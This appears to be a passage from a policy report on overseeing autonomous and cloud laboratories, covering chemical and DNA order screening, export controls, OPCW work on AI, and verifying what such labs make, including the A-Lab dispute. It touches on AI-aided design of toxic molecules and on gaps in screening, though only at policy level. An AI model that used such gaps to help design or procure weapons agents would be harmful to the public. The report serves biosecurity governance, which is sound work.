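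As with DNA, the supplier may not know who a cloud lab's client is. Reagents can come from the client, an outside supplier or the lab's own stock, according to *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, the SIPRI paper on export controls by Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025). If the lab uses its own stock, the client's project may not lead to any new purchase. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of a working group of scientific advisers, warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then provide "only a partial picture". It suggests that controls inside the lab's software, such as verified logins, logs and checks on submitted jobs, will become more important.

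### Why a chemical order is harder to interpret than a DNA order

Identifying a chemical is easier than identifying a piece of DNA. A supplier can check a commercial chemical's registry number against a list, whereas DNA screening requires aligning a sequence with dangerous ones, scoring the similarity, and deciding whether the match is close enough to matter.

It is hard to tell from a chemical order what the buyer will do with the chemical. Much of a gene order's purpose can be inferred from the sequence, which determines the protein the DNA encodes. But an order for a common reagent looks the same whether the reagent may go into a medicine, a dye, a battery or a poison. If governments flagged every chemical with a possible harmful use, they would flag most of an ordinary stockroom. They therefore control a fairly short list tightly and rely on suppliers to notice unusual quantities or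 customers for everything else.

A model's text can add more to the review of an order for a common reagent than to the review of a DNA order. A reviewer can learn a lot from a DNA sequence even if the scientist's explanation is poor, but the planned experiment is often the only thing that explains why a lab bought a common reagent. If the lab keeps the experiment file with the order, a reviewer has much more to work with than the supplier's invoice.

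### Who checks a molecule made to order

A custom-synthesis firm makes molecules to order, so its customers, like a DNA supplier's, have to tell it exactly what to make. The firm can check the requested structure against the chemical weapons schedules, national drug laws and export lists. Some legal entries cover whole families of structures, so comparing names is not enough, but software companies sell tools that apply the family rules automatically.

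The legal pressure to do this is mostly indirect. A firm that makes a controlled substance without permission breaks the law even if a customer asked for it, so it has a strong reason to check. But neither treaty has an equivalent of the new American rule for DNA, which will require approved screening software for federally funded orders. Chemistry also has no public test like NIST's, so outsiders can't compare the miss rates of firms' checks.

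There is little public evidence about actual practice. Brockmann and colleagues report that security concerns have led at least some cloud labs to screen the types of experiment that clients request. The OPCW report describes outreach as a way to encourage providers to know the control lists, check their users and have a process for identifying suspicious requests. Neither source shows that the whole industry screens. There is even less evidence about custom-synthesis firms, although large ones that serve drug companies have licences and reputations to protect.

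The software that plans how to make a molecule is often less tightly controlled than the laboratory. According to the OPCW report, companies offer some of these programs while doing little or nothing to verify users, and people can run open-source versions on their own computers. The report suggests that developers should verify users before giving them advanced capabilities, screen for attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test programs for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

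Even a perfect check against a list of controlled chemicals would miss a new toxic molecule. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues altered a commercial drug-discovery model to favour toxicity. It generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The team made none of the molecules. The general purpose criterion would cover any that someone made as a weapon, but a firm comparing structures with a list would find no matching entry. To catch such a molecule, the firm would need to predict its toxicity, question the customer, or have a chemist who recognises the danger.

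### Export controls on goods and knowledge

Export controls require a licence before certain items leave a country. For chemical and biological items, the most important lists come from the Australia Group, an informal group with 43 participants, including the EU and all its member states. Its lists cover chemical weapon precursors, dangerous organisms and toxins, and related equipment, software and technology. The EU combines them with lists from other international groups in its regulation on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

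Brockmann and colleagues describe how a client uses a cloud lab in another country. The client registers and plans an experiment. The lab runs it, often sharing results during the run, and then sends the client a report and sometimes a physical product. Different rules apply to the things that cross the border.

| What crosses the border | Example | How the controls treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | The client sends a sample, or the lab ships a product | The exporter needs a licence for a listed item, or for an unlisted one it knows may be for a weapons programme |
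| Technology | Instructions, interim results and the final data | The exporter needs a licence only for specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item |
| Software | The client uses the lab's planning program through a website | Countries disagree about whether giving access counts as an export |
| Technical assistance | The lab's staff help to design an experiment | The lab may need a licence, depending on the case |

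The rules for goods are the clearest, but they have nothing to apply to at a lab that exchanges only data with its customers, as Ginkgo's did at launch.

The rules for technology rarely apply to that data. Brockmann and colleagues think a client's instructions could count as controlled information but probably won't in practice. Results such as an improved molecular structure are usually early-stage research, which may fall under an exemption for basic science. A separate exemption covers information already in the public domain. Both exemptions protect ordinary scientific exchange, and without them, a vast amount of harmless work would need licences. But whether an exemption applies depends on the facts of each case, and a lab running experiments around the clock can't easily get a legal opinion on every file.

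The definition of technical assistance also fits automated labs poorly. It covers training, consulting and other services, and in the EU it includes support with development and testing. An automated lab may be providing such support when it runs a client's tests, but the definition was written with human advisers in mind. The case is easier to classify if the lab's staff, rather than an AI assistant, help the client design the experiment.

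Governments use "catch-all" controls as a fallback for items that are not on their control lists. An unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows, or the authorities have told it, that the item may be for a chemical or biological weapons programme. Like the general purpose criterion, this gives more weight to an item's purpose than to whether it is listed. But it depends on somebody knowing the purpose, and a young company with a small compliance team may not.

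Brockmann and colleagues doubt that customer checks would fully solve this. A cloud lab can ask for a business address and a university affiliation, but it is unclear how well the lab could verify them. They expect the checks to obstruct independent groups more than governments, because a state can use a real institute as its customer. There are also few warning signs once a project moves beyond listed chemicals and organisms.

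Prosecutors would also have trouble, because many countries require proof that the exporter intended to break the rules, and an automated lab may have run the whole job without any staff member considering its purpose. The lab's detailed logs would help investigators establish what happened, but would be much less useful for establishing what anyone intended. This is one reason the SIPRI paper recommends that governments contact cloud labs directly and explain the labs' obligations. A company that has been contacted can't easily claim later that it didn't know the rules. When the paper appeared, the Australia Group had not published guidance on internal compliance programmes, although several other export control groups had.

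According to the paper, it is highly unlikely that anyone could use a cloud lab for military-scale production without detection, and the main risk is in development and testing, which are only part of a weapons programme.

### Advanced materials

Autonomous labs also search for new alloys, fibres, coatings and battery materials. No treaty covers these as the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals. The main controls are export lists, especially those kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and by separate groups for nuclear and missile technology. Nuclear material is an exception because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects it.

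Many entries on these lists define a material by its performance, such as the strength or stiffness of a fibre, rather than by its exact composition. A lab may therefore not know that it has made a controlled material until it measures a sample. If a model is optimising for a listed property, improving that property may bring the material under control. The lab could add the relevant limits to its software, so that a result above a limit alerts a person before any sample or recipe goes abroad.

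Inside a country, these lists usually don't restrict making or selling the material. Ordinary chemical safety law applies, but it also tends to focus on larger amounts. Under the EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH, a company generally has to register a substance once it makes or imports a tonne a year, far more than an experimental lab would produce.

### The OPCW's work on AI and automated chemistry

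The OPCW set up a working group of 15 experts to study AI for a year, starting in January 2025. The group met in The Hague and Shanghai, heard 26 presentations and published its final report in March 2026. While the group was working, the OPCW and China held a four-day workshop for 39 participants from 28 countries. OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes sessions on automated laboratories, industrial safety and misuse by non-state groups, and says the organisation will run training on AI every year. In June 2026, the OPCW's annual workshop in Seoul on the peaceful uses of chemistry focused on AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026).

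The working group's main concern about automation is that it could change the signs of a weapons programme. Making highly toxic chemicals has traditionally required precursors, specialised equipment and practical experience that is difficult to write down. AI can now help plan a synthesis and choose reaction conditions, and a remote lab can do some of the physical work. A government looking for suspicious purchases and unusual concentrations of chemists might therefore see fewer of these signs than before.

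The report makes 16 recommendations. One is for the OPCW to monitor automated labs formally, meet their developers and run exercises based on real uses. Another is to keep an up-to-date list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software, with particular attention to products that anyone can use without verification. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026), a presentation of the findings, also recommends tracking how quickly automated labs become commercial products. These are sensible first steps, but they mainly give the OPCW information. The report acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it could contribute to certification standards.

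The group also wants a list of warning signs that national authorities can use. Its suggestions include making or buying toxic chemicals without a legitimate context, unusual queries to synthesis software, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new precursors. The last sign would need careful handling in an autonomous lab, because many such labs are designed to work through new compounds quickly. The group proposes workshops with national experts to develop the list, and its report gives no miss or false alarm rates for any of the signs.

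Other recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. Software could digitise and translate governments' declarations, extract the figures and look for inconsistencies, with an expert reviewing each record. The OPCW is also running an AI Research Challenge, whose four selected projects aim to improve chemical identification and forensics. Better analysis of declarations would help with the large sites they already cover, but would do little about a small laboratory that has nothing to declare.

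The group also proposes that the OPCW use AI to explore unlisted chemicals related to known weapons, and to find weaknesses in the schedules before somebody else does. This could help governments decide what to list next and help inspectors recognise unfamiliar substances. But the results would be dangerous if they leaked, so the OPCW would have to guard them closely, much as SecureDNA guards its list of controlled fragments.

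Hotchkiss and Mousannif describe the group's analysis as scientific and technical, and leave political decisions to the OPCW's Director-General and member states. Whether to impose new reporting duties on cloud labs would be one of those decisions. Until governments make it, an autonomous lab's obligations will depend mainly on which chemicals it handles, in what quantities and where, and hardly at all on whether a person or a model chose the experiment.

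## Measuring what was made

Purchase records, licences and screening results show what a lab was allowed to buy, but not what its robots did with the materials. To learn that, somebody has to examine the product. Analytical verification means measuring a sample to establish what it is, how pure it is and how much there is.

### Four questions about one sample

Suppose an analyst receives a vial of white powder from an autonomous lab. Identity is which substance the vial contains. Purity is the share of the powder made up of that substance. Quantity is the total amount, and function is what the substance does.

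Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. A powder can contain the expected compound at 60% purity, and the other 40% may matter more to a safety reviewer. A protein can have the right sequence but fold wrongly and do nothing. In the GPT-5 experiment, the glow of a well indicated function and, after calibration, quantity, but it gave almost no information about purity.

Function is the hardest of the four to check safely. Testing directly whether something is toxic or infectious means exposing cells or animals to it, which takes time and may require a high-containment laboratory. Analysts usually identify the substance instead and rely on what scientists already know about it. This works well for known poisons but is a poor guide to the effects of a molecule nobody has made before.

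### What the main instruments show

| Instrument | What it measures | What it shows well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass spectrometer | Masses of molecules and their fragments | Likely identity, even of traces | Some molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | Radio signals from atomic nuclei in a strong magnet | How atoms connect, purity and quantity | Traces, and usually mirror-image molecules |
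| X-ray diffraction | Angles at which a crystal scatters X-rays | The arrangement of atoms in a crystal | Glassy materials, traces, and crystals with similar patterns |
| DNA sequencer | The order of the letters in DNA | Which known genes and organisms the DNA matches | Anything without DNA, and what an unfamiliar gene does |

A mass spectrometer gives molecules an electric charge, often breaks them apart, and sorts the pieces by mass relative to charge. Software then compares the masses with a library of known substances. Chemists usually pass a mixture through a chromatograph first, so that its components reach the spectrometer at different times. Glucose and fructose contain the same atoms and have the same mass, so the analyst has to distinguish them by their arrival times or their fragments. Signal strength depends on how easily a molecule takes a charge as well as on how much of it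 is present, so the analyst needs a known amount of the same substance, or a close relative, to measure quantity.

NMR can distinguish glucose from fructose directly, because a nucleus responds to slightly different radio frequencies depending on the atoms around it. The area of a hydrogen peak is proportional to the number of hydrogen atoms producing it, so an analyst can measure quantity by adding a known amount of a different, pure compound. If *A* is the area of a peak and *H* the number of hydrogen atoms in each molecule that contribute to it, then

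amount of sample = amount of reference × (A_sample / H_sample) / (A_reference / H_reference).

For example, the analyst adds 0.10 millimoles of a reference whose peak comes from three hydrogens and has an area of 3.0. The substance being measured has a peak that comes from one hydrogen and has an area of 0.9, so the vial contains 0.09 millimoles of it. If the same weight of pure powder would contain 0.10 millimoles, the powder is 90% pure. However, NMR is much less sensitive than mass spectrometry, and background noise could hide a small amount of a potent substance.

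X-ray diffraction works on crystals, whose atoms lie in repeating layers. The layers scatter X-rays strongly only at angles that satisfy

nλ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers, θ is the angle of the beam to the layers and *n* is a whole number. A powder therefore produces a series of peaks that an analyst can compare with those of known crystals. A glass has no repeating layers and gives no sharp peaks. Two different crystals can also give nearly the same pattern if their layers have similar spacing and their atoms have similar numbers of electrons.

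A DNA sequencer reads many fragments of DNA, and software matches them to known genomes. This can reveal an unexpected organism in a sample, but it can't show whether the organism is alive. The sequencer reads only some of the DNA, so it can miss a rare contaminant. If a share *f* of the fragments comes from a contaminant and the machine reads *N* fragments at random, the chance of seeing none of it is about e^(−fN). With one contaminant fragment in a million and a million reads, that chance is 37%. With five million reads, it falls to 0.7%.

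### Looking for one thing or for anything

A targeted test looks for substances on a list. A laboratory might check a sample for one toxin with an antibody that binds only to it, or copy and read a single gene. Such tests are often quick and very sensitive, but a negative result covers only the substances on the list. An open-ended test records whatever the instrument can detect, and the laboratory identifies it afterwards. Examples include sequencing all the DNA in a sample and running a mass spectrometer across a wide range of masses.

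Even an open-ended test with a mass spectrometer detects only molecules that survive preparation and take a charge. A signal with no match in the library stays unidentified, and someone has to decide whether to investigate it. In a busy chemistry lab, most of these signals come from harmless by-products, so open-ended testing produces many more false leads than targeted testing.

An autonomous lab mostly uses targeted tests to check whether it made the intended product. Software can do this well. King recounts that a Stanford program called DENDRAL reached expert-level performance in the 1960s and 1970s at working out molecular structures from mass spectra and related data. But software that looks for the intended product may find it when it isn't there and ignore signs of something else, as chemists accused one of the best-known autonomous labs of doing.

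### The A-Lab's 41 new compounds

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes powders, heats them in furnaces and examines the results by X-ray diffraction. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals, and the team cross-checked them with predictions from Google DeepMind. *Nature* has since corrected the paper and changed "novel materials" in its title to "inorganic materials".

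For each target, the team trained a neural network to identify crystals from their diffraction patterns. The training set contained 200 simulated patterns, with realistic imperfections, for the predicted crystal and for each known crystal with the same elements. To analyze a real pattern, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of its connections switched off. It took the most common answer and used the share of versions that gave it as the confidence.

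A second program then checked this answer by Rietveld refinement, a standard method that adjusts a model crystal until its calculated pattern resembles the measured one. In simplified form, it minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the measured intensity at each angle, ŷᵢ is the calculated intensity and wᵢ is a weight. If the target made up half of the product or less, the lab tried another recipe. People reviewed cases where the automated fit was poor.

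Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected publicly within days. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton on a full re-analysis, which Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. It covers 43 products because the A-Lab team had made two more by reheating samples by hand. The team had classed 36 of the 43 as successes and seven as partial successes. Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of problem among the 36, and some compounds had more than one.

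| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

The most common problem involved target crystals in which two similar metals were supposed to occupy separate, regular positions. In real crystals, such metals often share positions at random, and chemists already knew the random versions of many of these compounds. One target was an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony atoms have 50 and 51 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and random crystals produce nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had probably made the random version, which is related to Naples yellow,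 a pigment family that dates back to ancient Egypt. For another target, the peak that would have distinguished the ordered crystal from the random one lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees.

They found significant problems with 42 of the 43 products. They accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%), but counted none as a new discovery because other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

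Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, had already replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He posted further data supporting the results, including evidence that the products contained the right elements, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. He accepted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples" (quoted in Chemistry World, 2024), but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous lab could do by itself. That is a fair defence of the robotics, but a weaker defence of the claim of 41 new materials, which depended on the refinement being right. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World that the approach was interesting but that a knowledgeable person still had to determine what the lab had made.

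### The corrected count

The *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues followed in 2026, more than two years after the paper. It says that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team also removed one compound it had mistakenly included in the training data and re-examined the remaining patterns by hand. Four of the 40 remaining successes were inconclusive, because other known crystals could explain the same patterns.

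| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |

The corrected figures add up (36 + 4 + 17 = 57). The 36 compounds in the corrected paper are a different set from the 36 in the re-analysis, which included the two hand-finished products and left out the partial successes. The old figures still appear on the PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper, where a one-sentence summary below the abstract gives the A-Lab's results as 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

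Part of the remaining gap between 36 successes and three comes from different definitions. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the product is a partly disordered version of it, while Leeman and colleagues consider the two versions different materials, because disorder can change properties such as magnetism and catalytic activity. The stricter definition is usually better for a safety reviewer, who needs to know what is in the vial rather than whether it is close to the plan.

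The rest of the gap reflects differences in evidence. Szymanski and colleagues say that none of the 36 patterns can be satisfactorily explained without the target, although many samples also contain prominent by-products. They had the original data, and outside reviewers examined the new analysis. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. The correction therefore uses better data, but the people who checked the patterns had also made the original claim. Neither re-analysis included new measurements of the powders by an outside laboratory.

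### The lab's reading of its data is also a model output

A diffraction pattern is physical evidence, but the claim that a sample is mostly the target material is an inference software draws from it. A reviewer should treat that claim as cautiously as a model's notes about its experiment. If the same organisation's models plan the experiment and interpret the result, a mistaken assumption can affect both. For example, the A-Lab's software planned to make ordered crystals and then looked for them in the results.

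Confidence scores don't solve this problem. The A-Lab's 100 network versions shared the same training and list of candidates, so they could all agree on a wrong answer if the right one was missing from that list. A good overall fit can also mislead. Leeman and colleagues point out that a slightly wrong peak shape can worsen the fit score as much as an unexplained peak. The wrong shape usually matters little, but an unexplained peak may mean that the sample contains something else. In one A-Lab sample, several unexplained peaks matched chromium oxide, a common impurity.

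Leeman and colleagues recommend trying to explain each result with known materials before accepting a new material, and measuring which elements a product contains as well as its structure. Dara, newer software at the A-Lab, partly does this. It searches combinations of known crystals, returns every combination that fits about equally well, and lists peaks that none of them explains. An overseer could use that list to select samples for further testing.

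The dispute also shows why a lab should keep its raw data. Outsiders could find the errors in the A-Lab's conclusions without repeating the experiments only because the team had published its patterns and fitted structures, not just a list of successes.

### What makes a measurement independent

Sending a sample to another laboratory helps little if the autonomous lab chose which sample to send. To check a product independently, an outside inspector could proceed as follows:

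1. After the run has finished, the inspector picks vials at random from the lab's full inventory, so the operator can't prepare a special sample in advance.
2. The inspector divides each sample into three sealed portions, one for the outside laboratory, one for the operator and one to keep in case of a dispute.
3. Everyone who handles a portion records the time, its weight and the condition of the seal. This record is the chain of custody, and it lets an investigator find out where a substitution or contamination could have happened.
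4. The inspector replaces the labels with code numbers and adds some reference samples. A blank, which contains none of the substances of interest, reveals contamination and false alarms. A sample with known contents reveals misses.
5. The analysts measure everything without knowing which samples are which, and report their results before anyone reveals the codes.

This last step is a blind test, which matters because an analyst who expects a particular compound may attribute an ambiguous peak to it, much as the A-Lab's software did.

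Robots could do some of this work cheaply by setting aside a small, barcoded portion of every product. But the lab owns the software that manages the stored portions, so an outsider needs to choose which ones to test and occasionally check the full set against the log of what the robots made.

Random sampling catches repeated production much better than a single incident. If an inspector tests a random share *s* of a lab's products and *k* of them are dangerous, the chance of testing at least one dangerous product is approximately

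1 − (1 − s)^k.

An inspector who samples 10% of products has a 10% chance of picking a dangerous one if there is only one, and an 88% chance of picking at least one if there are 20. To detect the danger, the test must also show that the sampled product is dangerous.

### How the OPCW checks its laboratories

The OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has spent decades building a system for outside analysis. It doesn't routinely test what autonomous labs make, but its system shows what such analysis needs to be reliable.

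The OPCW can send samples that inspectors or investigators collect to designated laboratories in its member states. The OPCW's own laboratory, just outside The Hague, runs the proficiency tests that the others must pass, according to *The verification regime's implementation* (2024). The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* says that the organisation doesn't disclose which laboratories worked on a case and that all of them sign confidentiality agreements. Secrecy makes it harder for a government to pressure the analysts, but it also means the public has to trust the OPCW's choice of laboratories.

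To earn OPCW designation for environmental samples, a laboratory must be accredited to an international quality standard and have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests. Its three most recent grades must be three As, or two As and a B. It normally has to take a test every calendar year, and the OPCW stops sending real samples to a laboratory that performs badly. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries as of March 2026. Four were temporarily suspended, which left 25 available. The OPCW has a separate designation for biomedical samples, such as blood, that requires more sensitive instruments.

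Each test imitates a real investigation. A laboratory receives six samples, and often one or two of the chemicals in them are missing from the databases, according to a presentation by Atas. It has 15 days from opening the samples to reporting its results. Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* reports that a British laboratory that helped prepare an earlier test spent months checking that the samples were suitable.

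In the test that ran from October 2025 to March 2026, the organisers added seven chemicals. OPCW (2026) gives grades for 25 regular participants, including laboratories seeking designation and some that already had it.

| Grade | Result | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven identified with enough evidence | 12 |
| B | Six identified with enough evidence | 8 |
| C | More identified than missed | 3 |
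| D | Fewer than half identified | 2 |

The 25 laboratories each had seven chemicals to identify, for a total of 175 chances. They failed to report the chemical only five times, a miss rate of about 3%. In another 23 cases, they reported the right chemical but didn't supply enough data to prove it. Counting those as misses too, as the OPCW does, raises the rate to 16%. One laboratory reported all seven chemicals correctly but received no credit for any.

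This rule addresses the central problem in the A-Lab dispute, which is that others can't tell whether an answer is correct without adequate evidence. An autonomous lab could follow the same principle by not recording a product as identified until its data met a published standard.

The OPCW is also strict about false alarms. According to Atas, reporting a false positive is grounds for failing the whole test, as is submitting the report late. NIST's proposed standard for DNA screening is far more lenient. The difference makes sense because a false alarm in screening takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a false finding of a chemical weapon could lead to an accusation against a government.

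After an error, a laboratory has to explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can take the next test. Like DNA suppliers taking NIST's test, the participants know they are being tested. The tests also concentrate on chemicals related to weapons, so an A shows that a laboratory can find those in difficult samples, but not that it would recognise every harmful product an autonomous lab could make.

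### Accounting for the material

A lab can also compare how much of a material it should have with how much it does have. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on this method, called material accounting, and the basic calculation works for any material that a lab can weigh:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − recorded use and shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a lab starts the month with 1,000 g of an ordinary reagent and receives another 500 g. Its records show that it used or shipped 905 g, and 583 g remains on the shelf at the end. The unaccounted material is

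1,000 + 500 − 905 − 583 = 12 g.

Whether 12 g matters depends on how accurately the lab measures. If each of the four figures has a standard deviation (a typical error) of 4 g and the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 4² + 4² + 4²) = 8 g. The 12 g difference is then 1.5 standard deviations. This is below the alarm level of three standard deviations, or 24 g, so the lab would record the difference and take no further action.

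The high threshold keeps false alarms rare. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a balance with nothing missing will exceed it about once in 740. A lab that balances 200 reagents every month would get a false alarm roughly every four months. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would raise that to four or five a month.

But the high threshold means the lab will miss small losses. With a real loss of 12 g, measurement error would push the measured loss above 24 g only about 7% of the time. The alarm would catch a loss of 24 g half the time and a loss of 40 g about 98% of the time. More accurate scales would improve all these figures.

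Combining several months helps to reveal a steady loss. If 12 g goes missing every month, the total after three months is 36 g. The combined standard deviation rises only to about 11.3 g, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so the intermediate stocktakes cancel out. The total loss is now 3.2 standard deviations, enough to trigger the alarm.

Robots make records of material use more reliable. The A-Lab's robots weigh each powder with an automatic dispenser, so the software has a measurement of how much went into each mixture. People still load and refill the supply bottles, which hold 50 to 100 g, and the entries they make need separate checking. The software also has to distinguish measurements from estimates. The control design proposed by Zhang and colleagues would mark any value the software filled in for a missing reading.

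When material is missing, someone may have taken it, but it may also have stuck to a container, spilled or evaporated. In one set of A-Lab experiments, a phosphate ingredient evaporated during heating and changed the composition of every sample. An investigator would need the experiment records to tell which of these happened.

A perfect material balance doesn't prove that a lab is safe. The records will still balance if someone logs use that never happened, replaces missing powder with something of the same weight, or uses the recorded amount of reagent to make a different product. They also leave out anything that entered the building without a record. The method fails for cells and DNA, because a few cells can grow into billions and enzymes can copy a trace of DNA many times over. The weight of the starting material is therefore a poor guide to how much of either a lab could have.

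### Time, cost and who checks today

Basic measurements can keep up with the robots. The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, and each diffraction scan took eight minutes, or about 47 hours in total. That is 12% of the time available. Interpreting the scans properly takes much longer. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people have to analyse every sample, an AI-driven lab may be no faster than a traditional one.

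Full outside analysis of every product would be slower still. At the pace of an OPCW test, with six samples every 15 days, a single laboratory would need about 2.4 years to examine 353 products. Routine work would be faster, because confirming an expected product is easier than finding unknown traces in a complex sample. Even so, outsiders could realistically test only some of a busy lab's products.

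Nobody seems to have published the cost of outside verification for an autonomous lab. Instrument time may be the smaller part of that cost, since a lab would also have to pay for expert interpretation and secure transport and storage. The OPCW says its designated laboratories need specialised facilities and long-term investment. The cheapest way to start would be to run targeted tests on random samples and use open-ended analysis for anything unexpected.

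No autonomous lab appears to have publicly described a programme in which an outside party regularly selects and measures its products. The closest examples come from ordinary science. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes how collaborating laboratories ran their own experiments and confirmed AI-generated ideas for new uses of drugs. Leeman and colleagues cite work in which Yamamoto and colleagues found that one of the A-Lab's target compounds had a different crystal structure from the predicted one. Such work tests a scientific claim, usually months later, and doesn't establish what else a lab made.

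Commercial labs have released even less evidence. The roadmap says that several of the best-funded companies had published little peer-reviewed validation by July 2026, including Lila Sciences, which had raised about half a billion dollars, and Periodic Labs, which had raised $300 million. It calls for the same verification from companies as from public laboratories. Customers can't easily do this verification themselves. When a cloud lab returns only data, as Ginkgo's did at launch, the customer never receives a sample to send elsewhere, so any outside measurement depends on the operator granting access.

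## Products assembled from parts that look harmless

Measuring a finished product can show what a lab made, but most checks happen before the product exists. A DNA supplier reviews one order, a chemical distributor one purchase, and a lab's software one experiment file. Each check can correctly find its item harmless and still let a dangerous project through, because the danger may come from a combination of items, a later step or the purpose of the work.

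In the GPT-5 experiment, the product glows green although none of its ingredients does. The glow, which is harmless, appears only after robots mix the DNA template with the cell extract and an energy source and keep the mixture warm, so testing every bottle in the stockroom would not have revealed it.

EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that a segment of DNA from a pathogen is generally harmless by itself. Its danger depends on what somebody does with it afterwards. A DNA order tells the supplier what the customer wants and who the customer is, which IFP considers the two most useful facts for screening, but not what the customer will do with the DNA. Chemical purchases are similar, since an unlisted chemical can be one reaction away from a listed one. In a lab's instructions, each command to move or warm a liquid may be routine even if the product is dangerous.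 Safety software can keep two incompatible liquids apart only if somebody has already written a rule about that pair.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the general problem the "streetlight effect", after the habit of searching wherever the light is best. Each part of the American biosecurity system can detect only the concerns that its own tools address. Sequence screening covers sequences and export licensing covers listed goods, so a project that raises no concern in either may never get an overall review.

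Making these checks stricter would not help much, because parts that look harmless usually are, and a supplier that refused to sell them would stop a lot of ordinary research.

### Pooling order records

Each DNA supplier sees only its own orders. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) therefore recommends that the US government either create a federal database of DNA orders or encourage a platform where suppliers can share information. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also calls for a way for suppliers to share data, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

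The main drawback is the risk to confidentiality. An order can reveal a company's unpublished drug or enzyme, and many suppliers have promised not to share their customers' sequences. A central database would hold thousands of these secrets, and a thief or a careless employee could expose them all. Cryptographic methods like SecureDNA's could let suppliers compare orders without revealing them, but an investigator who follows up a match still needs to see the order and the customer's name.

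Pooling also creates a new source of false alarms, because the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of orders. Among *n* orders there are

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs. A million orders make about 500 billion pairs, so software that wrongly flagged only one harmless pair in a billion would still produce 500 false alarms. Cloud labs would add to them, since a lab that buys DNA for many clients has many unrelated projects under one customer name. The records would need to identify the client as well as the lab.

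The Senate's DNA screening bill proposes a narrower version, in which suppliers compare only suspicious orders. That protects more customers and produces fewer alarms, but it does little about orders that no supplier finds suspicious, which are the main reason to pool records. A limited system still seems a sensible start, mostly because it would help suppliers recognise a customer whom another supplier has refused.

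Monrad and colleagues want to combine warning signs from the whole biological supply chain, not just DNA orders. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, is starting a programme that will focus first on contract research organisations, automated labs and suppliers of biological materials. Sentinel Bio also wants better ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement. Suppliers may hesitate to report a customer if they fear blame for serving that customer earlier, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests a no-fault reporting system for suspicious orders.

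The European Union is already planning something like a shared record for chemicals. The European Commission's *monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025), a proposal to replace the EU's two existing regulations, includes a central electronic system for licences, customer checks and quantities traded. The Commission's estimates for this system and a related information repository total up to €26 million, including staff. They would make the trade in listed chemicals much easier to monitor, but not the trade in unlisted ones.

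### Listing chemicals by family

The law has done more about unlisted drug precursors than about any other part of this problem. Regulators have traditionally listed chemicals one at a time, after authorities find them in illegal production. In its proposal, the European Commission says this is too slow, because producers can often switch to a closely related chemical faster than regulators can list the original. These substitutes are known as designer precursors, which the proposal defines as precursors with no known legitimate use except research and innovation.

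Recent European listings show the delay. The EU's drugs agency carried out its first precursor assessments in 2025 (EUDA, 2026). They led to controls on nine individual chemicals, which began to apply on September 18, 2026, at least eight months later.

A family listing covers close relatives in advance. It starts from a base molecule and specifies which changes to it the law also covers. If the rule names *k* positions on the molecule and allows *m* choices at each, it covers up to

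mᵏ

structures. With three positions and four choices at each, that is 64 structures. With six positions and ten choices, it is a million, most of which nobody has ever made. The breadth of the family therefore matters a great deal to the people who must check products against it.

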